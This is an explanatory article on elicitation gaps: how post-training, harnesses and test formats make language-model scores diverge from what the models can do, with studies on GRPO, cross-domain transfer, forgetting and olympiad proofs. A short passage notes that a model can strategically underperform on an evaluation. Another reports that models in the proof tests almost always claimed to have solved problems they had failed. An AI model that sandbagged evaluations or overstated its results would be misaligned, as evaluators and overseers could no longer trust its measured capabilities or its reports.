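# Elicitation gaps: how uneven post-training makes a language model strong on some benchmarks and weak on similar tasks

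## What is an elicitation gap?

An elicitation gap is the difference between the best score a language model could reach on a task and the score it gets in a particular test. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers, buyers and regulators judge them largely by test scores. A model's score depends both on what it can do and on how well its training and the test conditions elicit, or bring out, that ability. Developers prepare their models for some kinds of task much more than for others, so a model can score near its best on one test and far below it on a similar-looking one.

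The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the capabilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. Some of this unevenness comes from what the models can do and some from how well their abilities are elicited, and a score alone does not show how much comes from each.

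### Training, tests and harnesses

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given passage. It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the passage. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the model to predict the next token across a huge body of web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

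The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, gave the name in a full sentence, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but only Tülu 3 stated it in a form that a user or grading program could easily use.

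Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it has three main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people, or increasingly other AI models, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer then typically trains a second model to predict those choices, and trains the language model to write answers that the second model rates highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of preferences. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, the check compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

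All of these methods require a developer to choose which tasks to train on. Someone has to collect the example answers for SFT, and RLVR works only where an automatic check exists. Other tasks improve only through transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone, so the choice of tasks matters more than it once did.

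Developers and evaluators measure the outcome with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls what a benchmark is supposed to measure the "measurement construct" and gives as an example the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The score records only how many correct answers the grader found, in one format and under one group of settings.

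Many of those settings belong to the harness, the software around the model in a test, which sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts. A model on its own only takes in text and puts out text, so to repair a program it needs software that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Some engineers distinguish the harness from the "scaffold" of instructions and tool descriptions, while others use "harness" for everything that isn't the model, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Under the broader definition, a score always depends on both the model and the harness. Even a formatting mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero, according to Lambert in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

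### The gap and its effort budget

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common ways of getting more out of a finished model. An evaluator can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or set several copies to criticize one another. Further training is also an option. The best score a model can reach on a task within a stated budget of prompting, tools and further training is its ceiling. Write C for the ceiling, S for the score in a given test and E for the elicitation gap. Then

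E = C − S

C depends on the stated budget and has no value until somebody specifies one. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects, with a simple harness. The best public harness known to run the same model reached 62.2%. For this same model, the gap in the first test is zero if the budget covers only the simple harness, but at least 29 points if it covers a harness that engineers built with this benchmark in mind.

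A budget can also be too large. With enough further training, C would measure what the model could learn rather than what it could already nearly do. If that training included the test's answers, C would approach 100 for almost any model. A useful budget therefore specifies the kind and amount of training, the tools, the number of attempts and the computation per attempt, and it excludes the final test questions from tuning.

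In practice, nobody observes C. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a capability as an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve, which is close to a ceiling. But the best score an evaluator has found so far is only a lower bound on C, so subtracting S from it gives a lower bound on the gap.

Published results often omit the elicitation conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models and argued that a capability claim that omits these conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

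### Two models on one test

The gap does the most damage in comparisons. Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test, and the same effort budget defines both ceilings. Each score equals the ceiling minus the gap, so S_A = C_A − E_A and S_B = C_B − E_B. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

S_A − S_B = (C_A − C_B) − (E_A − E_B)

The difference between two models' leaderboard scores equals the difference between their ceilings minus the difference between their gaps, where a model's gap is how far its score falls short of its ceiling. If we take the ceiling as the measure of ability, the score difference equals the ability difference only when the two gaps are equal. The gaps can be large, as long as they are equal, so two models that both fall 30 points short still compare correctly. The weaker model scores higher when the stronger model's gap is larger by more than the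 difference between their ceilings.

An invented example with two similar tasks, X and Y, shows how far this can go.

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of A | 70 | 70 |
| Score of A | 68 | 50 |
| Gap of A | 2 | 20 |
| Ceiling of B | 75 | 75 |
| Score of B | 60 | 70 |
| Gap of B | 15 | 5 |
| A's score minus B's | 8 | −20 |
| A's ceiling minus B's | −5 | −5 |

On X, the identity gives −5 − (2 − 15) = 8, so A leads by 8 points. On Y, it gives −5 − (20 − 5) = −20, so A trails by 20. B's ceiling is 5 points higher on both tasks, so the 28-point swing from X to Y comes entirely from the gaps.

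Someone who saw only the four scores would probably conclude that A specializes in X and B in Y. This would be true if all four gaps were zero, because each score would then equal its ceiling. The four scores aren't enough to determine both the four ceilings and the four gaps, so choosing between the two accounts requires other evidence.

One possible cause of this pattern is task familiarity, which is how well training has prepared a model for a test's format and type of question, apart from the ability the test is meant to measure. A's developer may have trained it on thousands of questions formatted like those in X and hardly any formatted like those in Y.

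Giving both models an identical prompt is fair in one sense, but it does not make E_A equal E_B. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a prompt that works badly on a given model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one. It advises keeping the scoring identical and letting the prompts vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A more drastic remedy, train-before-test, gives every model the same task-specific training before testing it, in the hope of bringing the gaps closer together. The usual practice is direct evaluation, which tests a model as released. Direct evaluation is the right choice for a buyer who will use the model without further training, in conditions like those of the test, because that buyer needs to know S rather than C.

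### What the gap is not

Contamination means that a test's own questions or answers appear in the training data. Its effect is opposite to that of an elicitation gap, since a model that has memorized answers scores above its ability. A ceiling measured on the same questions is inflated too. Task familiarity is harder to separate from contamination. Some benchmarks, including the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, come with official practice questions. Lambert considers training on the MATH and GSM8K practice sets rational for a laboratory that does not use the benchmark to track its progress. This training does not expose the test questions, but it makes the model familiar with their style. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists both a benchmark's contents and its formats under contamination risk. The distinction is still useful because secrecy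 helps keep test questions out of the training data but does not stop anyone from training a model on similar ones.

A missing ability means that the ceiling, C, is itself low. If two models both score 50 on a test, one with a ceiling of 52 can barely improve within the budget, while one with a ceiling of 70 has a large gap. More elicitation effort can help tell them apart. A jump in the score proves that there was a gap, but a failure to improve may only mean that nobody tried the right method. The test may also be flawed, and Anthropic advises that when a leading model never passes a task in many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

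Scores also contain random error. Models usually choose their tokens partly by chance, so the same model in the same harness scores differently from one run to the next. During work on Olmo 3, an open model, Lambert and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a one-point difference between two press releases as noise. More trials reduce this error, and NIST, the US standards agency, has shown how statistical models can estimate it efficiently for 22 leading models. More trials don't reduce an elicitation gap. If the prompt is bad, a thousand runs will measure S very precisely without changing E.

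*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a model can also underperform strategically on an evaluation. This lowers S too, but it calls for different remedies than poor preparation or a clumsy prompt.

### Where the idea came from

METR, an independent organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used the term "elicitation gap" in March 2024, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. METR was worried about underestimating risk, because thieves could fine-tune a stolen model and the many users of a released one would try prompts that no evaluator had thought of. In guidelines for evaluators, it therefore aimed to measure the capability that "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" would make accessible, and proposed a procedure for separating fixable failures from real ones. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet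 carried out a full evaluation that followed them.

METR (2024) also published experiments that give a rough size for the gap. On 195 tasks, mostly in computing and question answering, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time in a simple harness. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, reached 30% in the same harness. METR's own work on prompts, tools and action selection raised that to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The first gain is probably somewhat overstated, because METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model. The second is much smaller than the near-doubling on SWE-bench Verified. Much of that contrast may arise because METR kept its tasks out of the development of its harness, while the top public harnesses often build in knowledge of the benchmark.

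In March 2025, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, published *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* in Interconnects. He compared a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season, and post-training to the team's work on aerodynamics and other systems during the year. He said the best teams gain more from that work than from changing the chassis between seasons. His example was OLMoE, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through new post-training, with most of the pretraining unchanged. A year later, Lambert still wrote that "Base models determine the ceiling", but he left open whether large-scale reinforcement learning also teaches new abilities, a question on which researchers disagree.

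Usage has since widened. Under the July 2026 guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, elicitation need not aim for a model's upper limit, only for the level that matters for the question being asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the similar term "evaluation gap" for a different problem, the failure of pre-release tests to predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Systems that score well on these tests often perform worse in practice than their scores suggest.

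## How can training raise one score and leave a similar task untouched?

Post-training can raise a score by changing several things in a model, and some of these changes carry over to similar tasks much better than others. The model may learn the answer format a test requires, which strategy to start with, the skill being tested, or whatever satisfies a reward that checks only part of the task. Most experiments on this use open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers can train them repeatedly and change one thing at a time. The effects may differ in size in the models that leading laboratories train, which are larger and trained on many more kinds of task.

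### Format, strategy, skill and reward

Suppose a grading program reads only what follows the word "Answer:". A model that solves the problem but leaves out that word gets no credit, and training on a few examples of the expected format can raise its score. This helps on any test with the same convention, but not on one that requires a letter in a box. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured how many examples it takes before this kind of learning levels off. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3 8B on increasing numbers of practice problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the errors in each wrong answer. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

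A copy of the model trained on 1,000 chat-style examples scored 14.7% on the GSM8K test, while a copy trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems scored 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same test problems, it preferred the chat-trained copy 84.4% of the time because of the style that copy had learned from the chat examples.

Strategy is harder to observe than format. A model may multiply two six-digit numbers correctly when it writes out the partial products but fail when it answers at once. Training it to write out its working by default then raises its arithmetic score without teaching it any new arithmetic, but the same habit can hurt its performance on tasks that call for a short reply. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model fine-tuned on worked mathematics solutions that was asked to write a resignation email.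 Its output included words like "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The useful amount of working also varies by domain. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on one domain at a time, and answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in coding, logic and table reading. Neither observation cleanly separates strategy from skill, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence on format.

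Learning the skill itself should transfer to the widest range of tasks. A model that learns to track units in word problems will also make fewer mistakes in physics questions and invoices. The continued fall in reasoning errors on GSM8K probably reflects some of this learning, although a better default strategy could produce the same pattern.

The last mechanism is a reward that checks only the final answer. *DAPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that gives a reward of 1 if the final result matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. To make the matching reliable, the system's developers used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such a reward gives all correct answers to a problem the same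 credit, however the model reached them. On a problem that asks for the largest number with some property, one model might try small cases, spot a pattern and answer 12, while another proves that 12 is the largest. Both get full reward, but the first model would have no proof to give on a test that asks for one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also tried process supervision, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning. This checks more of the task, but only works if the second model can judge the steps.

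### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a widely used algorithm for RLVR. For each problem, the current model writes a group of answers: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO*. A checker gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for every answer, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

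Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Finally, training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. It also limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens in any wrong step that came before a right result.

Suppose a group of 16 answers has four correct ones, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model.

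The share of useful groups therefore depends on the model's success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. Subtracting the chance that all 16 succeed gives the share of groups that produce any learning.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
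| 50% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

In an invented example, tasks X and Y contain the same kind of puzzle, and the model's reasoning reaches the right solution in 10% of attempts on either. X requires the solution in a box, a format the model always gets right. Y requires it in a structured data block, which the model writes correctly in only 1% of attempts. The success rate is therefore 10% on X and 0.1% on Y. Out of 1,000 problems from each task, about 815 groups from X produce an update, compared with about 16 from Y. As the score on X climbs toward 50%, nearly every group from X produces an update, while Y stays at 0.1% unless something else raises it, so the gap grows from about 10 points to about 50. A few fine-tuning examples of the data block before reinforcement learning would have raised Y's starting rate to 10% as well.

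Several things reduce this effect in practice. A lone success among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.87, more than twice that of each success in the group with four, so the model learns more from each rare success. Real tasks also mix easy and hard problems, so a task with a low average score can still include a few problems that give regular feedback. Training on X may also help with Y a little, and a rise from 0.1% to 1% makes useful groups nine times as common. On X, useful groups also become rare as the score approaches 100%. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on problems at the edge of what the model can do. But this curriculum cannot start on a task with no successes.

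Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, observed the imbalance while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on three tasks at once. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it matches people with properties from a list of clues, and in a text version of ARC, it infers a rule from three examples. ARC produced useless groups much more often than Zebra did, so it contributed less to training than its share of the problems. The standard methods also kept favoring Countdown after its score was high. Zebra was ahead of Countdown for roughly the first 50 steps, so the early lead didn't determine the outcome.

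*DAPO* discards useless groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. In its mathematics training, this step raised the score on AIME 2024, an American school competition, from 42 to 50. Ramesh and colleagues note that when a model trains on several tasks, the refilled batch contains more problems from tasks with fewer useless groups. Their method instead gives more weight to lagging tasks and keeps sampling until each has its intended share of useful groups. It raised the score on the worst task by 16 to 28 points over standard GRPO and by about 6 over *DAPO*, so the model had been capable of doing better on the weak tasks than standard training had achieved. In the nine-task version, however, the setting that helped the worst task most also lowered the average score.

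### What carries over from one domain to another

Huan and colleagues studied whether training on mathematics improves performance on other tasks. They first tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Gains transferred to other tasks more consistently in models tuned with reinforcement learning than in models tuned with SFT. Because those models differed in many other ways, the team then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics examples. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B generated solutions, and the model imitated those that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives scores in percent, and its SFT column is for the version that imitated the larger model's long "thinking" answers.

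| Benchmark | What it tests | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| OlympiadBench | Competition mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
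| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT on mathematics raised the AIME score by 39 points but lowered the score on OlympiadBench, a similar benchmark, by 3. Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table, but by 43 points on AIME, 6 on OlympiadBench and less than 1 on IFEval. The ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to above 65% with no planning problems in the training data, a gain too large to credit to planning skill alone. A base model could gain much of that by learning to finish its answers in a readable form.

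Huan and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by how much each changes the model. In the email example, 158 tokens in the SFT model's output had a different rank among the base model's predictions, compared with 14 for the reinforcement learning model. Longer outputs inflate such counts, but the average shift in token probabilities was also larger for the SFT model. These results fit how the methods work, since reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, while SFT trains it to imitate another model's writing.

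*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to four domains. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on each domain, using GRPO with 5,000 problems and eight answers per problem. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, and the puzzle set contained 36 other types of reasoning puzzle. The next table shows the gain in percentage points between the first and last training steps.

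| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 18 to 26 points whatever the model trained on. The logic score rose from 21% to 98% with logic training and never passed 33% without it. On GPQA, the untrained model scored only 8% to 11%, although guessing among the four options would earn 25%, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. The mathematics-trained model gained 9 points but finished at 19.6%, still below chance, so the gain is no evidence that it learned any science.

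To guard against this problem, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 examples from each of six domains, continued every run until its scores levelled off, and checked whether the pattern held in the larger model, which follows instructions better from the start. In both models, mathematics, coding and science improved after training on other domains, while logic, predicting what a program will do, and table reading improved mainly after training on their own examples. Training on other domains also readily raised scores on easier tests such as MATH500, but raised scores on the harder AIME much less.

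The effect of *DAPO*-style reinforcement learning and related methods on other domains can be positive in one study and negative in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles and hurt coding. In Huan and colleagues' study, however, it raised the programming score by 11 points, and in Yang and colleagues' study it barely changed the puzzle score. The starting model, problems and tests evidently matter as much as the domains.

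### Why similar tasks can be far apart for a model

Training raised the score of Yang and colleagues' model from 21% to 98% on knights and knaves puzzles, but only from 2.8% to 6.2% on other logic puzzles. A person who became nearly perfect at knights and knaves would have practiced testing assumptions and looking for contradictions, and would expect to do better at the other puzzles too. Training on one task helps a model with another if the same changes to the model make correct answers more likely on both. That may not be true of tasks that people group together by subject or by the reasoning they would use.

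Both teams suspect that pretraining explains much of the pattern. Web text contains a great deal of mathematics and code, so a base model may need only a little more training to do well at them, and almost any reinforcement learning can provide it. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Logic grids and liar puzzles are rarer in web text, so a model may have to learn them from training examples of those puzzles. This explanation is still a hypothesis because neither team measured what the pretraining data contained.

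Pretraining can't explain differences between models that share a base. Cheng and colleagues compared their own 32B model, trained on all six domains, with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model that also began as Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.9% for their model. On Zebra puzzles, with partial credit, it scored 0.5%, compared with 45.2%. The same base model could learn the puzzles once its training included them, so Open-Reasoner-Zero's low score need not reflect a basic weakness in logic.

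### When training lowers other scores

Some training makes a model worse at other tasks. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model on either a full range of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The version trained on mostly hard problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. On LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, the two versions differed by only 0.4 points. A developer who tracked only AIME and LiveCodeBench would have missed the lower HumanEval score.

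The order of training also affects scores. Yang and colleagues scored a science-trained model at 38.3% on GPQA, and further training on mathematics lowered that to 25.4%, about the score expected from guessing. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. The worst three-stage order, science then mathematics then logic, ended with 63.8% on logic, even though logic came last and training on logic alone gave 88.1%. Mixing the three domains from the start avoided most of these losses and gave 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that training on a mixture of all six domains matched or beat training on one domain at a time.

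In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) tested whether every stage of post-training erodes what a model learned earlier, using models that developers had released. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a training stage on about 100 sub-benchmarks. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong, because an average score can hide these losses when the model gains as many questions as it loses. They also corrected for lucky guesses, because if two models guess at random on yes-or-no questions, the first will be right and the second wrong on about a quarter of them.

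They found much less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had led them to expect. Teaching base models to follow instructions or to reason mostly caused what they called low losses (below 10%) or moderate losses (10% to 20%), alongside large gains in mathematics and logic. Losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Reasoning models trained only on a narrow area such as mathematics or code forgot more than models trained on a mixture, which agrees with the smaller experiments.

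Unlike Huan and colleagues, Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning. The released models they compared varied in starting point, data and amount of training, which could hide a real difference. Huan and colleagues held those things fixed in a controlled test, but they used only one base model and one body of mathematics data. Most likely, training a model only to imitate another model's mathematics solutions causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning on the same problems, and a broad mixture of data protects a model under either method.

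Some of the apparent forgetting came from answers in the wrong format. When asked who was president of the United States, a coding model might reply with a program that contained the answer. Other models gave a number when the grader required the letter labeling that option. Specialized base models seemed to have large losses when Harmon and colleagues tested them with a plain chat prompt, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed much of the loss. HaluEval may be a similar case. SFT lowered the score of Huan and colleagues' model from 35.7% to 2.3%, but the test normally asks for a yes or a no, so a model that had only forgotten how to spot invented facts would still be right about half the time.

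## How far apart are scores on similar tasks in practice?

The same model's scores on two related tasks often differ by 20 to 40 points, and in one case from 2025 they differed by almost 80. Some of these differences shrank when someone changed the prompt or trained the model a little more, so they were largely elicitation gaps. In other cases, further prompting or training did not reduce the difference, or nobody has reported trying. The evidence comes from small open models that researchers trained themselves and from leading models tested as released.

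### Practice questions and test questions

Where a benchmark comes with official training questions, developers may train on those but not on the test questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, broke this rule on purpose to see what difference it makes. They trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another copy, the "oracle", on the test questions themselves, and then gave both copies the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the oracle's lead as a share of the oracle's score:

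OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

P is the percentage of test questions a copy answers correctly in a single attempt. If the oracle scores 80% and the other copy scores 60%, the OPG is 25%.

The team trained two small open models, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. Besides MATH and GSM8K, they used DeepScaler, a collection of competition mathematics, and HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish medical exams. The table gives the 7B model's scores in percent.

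| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on 10% of training set | Trained on full training set | Trained on test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

Training on the test itself gave almost no advantage. The OPG stayed between about −0.8% and 1.1% for both model sizes. It was similarly small with *DAPO*, with Llama-3-8B, and on three benchmarks outside mathematics.

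Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between the two sets of questions, which are so alike that practicing on one prepares a model for the other. The training method probably contributes too. GRPO trains a model only on its own answers and whether they were right, so a test question that the model never solves gives it nothing to memorize. SFT trains the model on full answers, and the OPG under SFT ranged from about 5% to 36%. But SFT on the training set also lowered every score, for example from 68.8% to 42.0% for the 7B model on MATH, so these larger values partly reflect damage from the training.

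The HeadQA results show a clear elicitation gap. Before training, the 3B model scored 55.0% and the 7B model 52.2%. After reinforcement learning on the full training set, they scored 67.2% and 75.2%. Training on a tenth of the questions was enough to produce 21 points of the 7B model's 23-point gain. So little training, which rewarded only correct final answers, can hardly have taught the model that much medicine. The 7B model most likely already knew more than the 3B model but was worse at showing it on this test.

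### When the questions change

A low OPG shows that a model is well prepared for questions like those it was trained on. To test how far this extends to less similar questions, Chen and colleagues used a language model to map about 45,000 problems by similarity of wording and meaning. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80, each farther from the training problems than the last. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the nearest group, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 on the next three, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3B model gained 2.25 points on the nearest group and lost 3.75 on the farthest.

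The team concludes that narrow training can harm performance on distant problems. The gains fade in both models, so that finding is convincing. The losses are less convincing, since a drop of 2.5 points on 80 problems amounts to two problems. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models lacked the ability to solve the distant problems, because the team didn't train them on those problems.

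Varying the difficulty of the training problems gave a more mixed result. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted MATH problems into five levels, and the team trained a separate copy of the 7B model on each. Averaged over all levels, the five copies scored nearly the same, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the copy trained on those problems scored 64.0%, while the copy trained on the easiest level scored 52.0%, the same as the model before training.

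Much of that 12-point advantage seems to come from having seen the same problems. On new problems of the hardest level, the two copies scored 52.5% and 50.0%. Hard practice did help the 3B model on new hard problems, raising its score from 22.5% to 47.5%, compared with 32.5% after easy practice. These last figures are somewhat inflated, because the team kept the version from each training run that scored best on the same test.

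The largest drop came from changing the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote problems so that each one stated a false rule and required the tested model to use it. One problem changed how to count a number's divisors. Normally, you add one to each exponent in the prime factorization and multiply the results, so 12 = 2² × 3 has 3 × 2 = 6 divisors. Under the new rule, you add the results instead, which gives 5. The model factored 12 correctly but still multiplied and answered 6. The trained 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

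Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recite what they have memorized instead of reasoning. They report no scores on the rewritten problems for the models before reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show that this training caused the failure. It also doesn't show that the models lack the ability to solve these problems. Adding 3 and 2 is no harder than multiplying them, and a prompt with a worked example of a changed rule might have been enough to stop the models from reciting.

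### Final answers and proofs

In spring 2025, leading models did very well on the AIME, where each answer is a whole number, but very badly on the USAMO, which requires full proofs. The AIME is a qualifier for the USAMO, the American mathematics olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME 2025 in *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). On USAMO 2025 it received 10.3 of 42 points, about 25%.

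The USAMO figure comes from *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so contamination was unlikely for those models. Each of 11 models attempted the six problems four times, and two graders with olympiad experience marked each proof out of seven points. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out after the problems were public, got 12.6 of 42 points (30%). Seven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 attempts earned full marks.

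The two competitions differ in difficulty as well as form. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded proofs by language models, found that accuracy fell as problems got harder, from 87.5% on the preliminary round of the British olympiad to 68.1% on the Baltic Way competition and 35.1% on a set of USAMO problems. The high accuracy on the British problems shows that having to write a proof did not by itself make the models fail.

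Some of the failures still looked like habits from training on final answers. Petrov and colleagues saw many models put an answer in a box when the problem didn't call for one. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, but then reasoned that it should give a single number and boxed only 2. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

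By July 2025 there was a more direct sign of an elicitation gap. Balunovic and colleagues tested six models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also requires proofs. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and human graders scored only the winner. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38%, compared with 95% on the AIME. xAI's Grok 4 scored 12%, compared with 91%, partly because many of its responses gave an answer with hardly any explanation. After looking at some of the unselected proofs, one grader estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament. The models could therefore write much better proofs than they usually did. But even with 32 tries, almost none of them earned any points on problems 2 and 6, which looks more like a missing ability.

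Other teams reported better results with models from the same summer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google's announcement that an advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO, and a paper titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. In the tests by Balunovic and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points, too few for a bronze medal. If the claim in that title is right, most of the model's shortfall in those tests was an elicitation gap.

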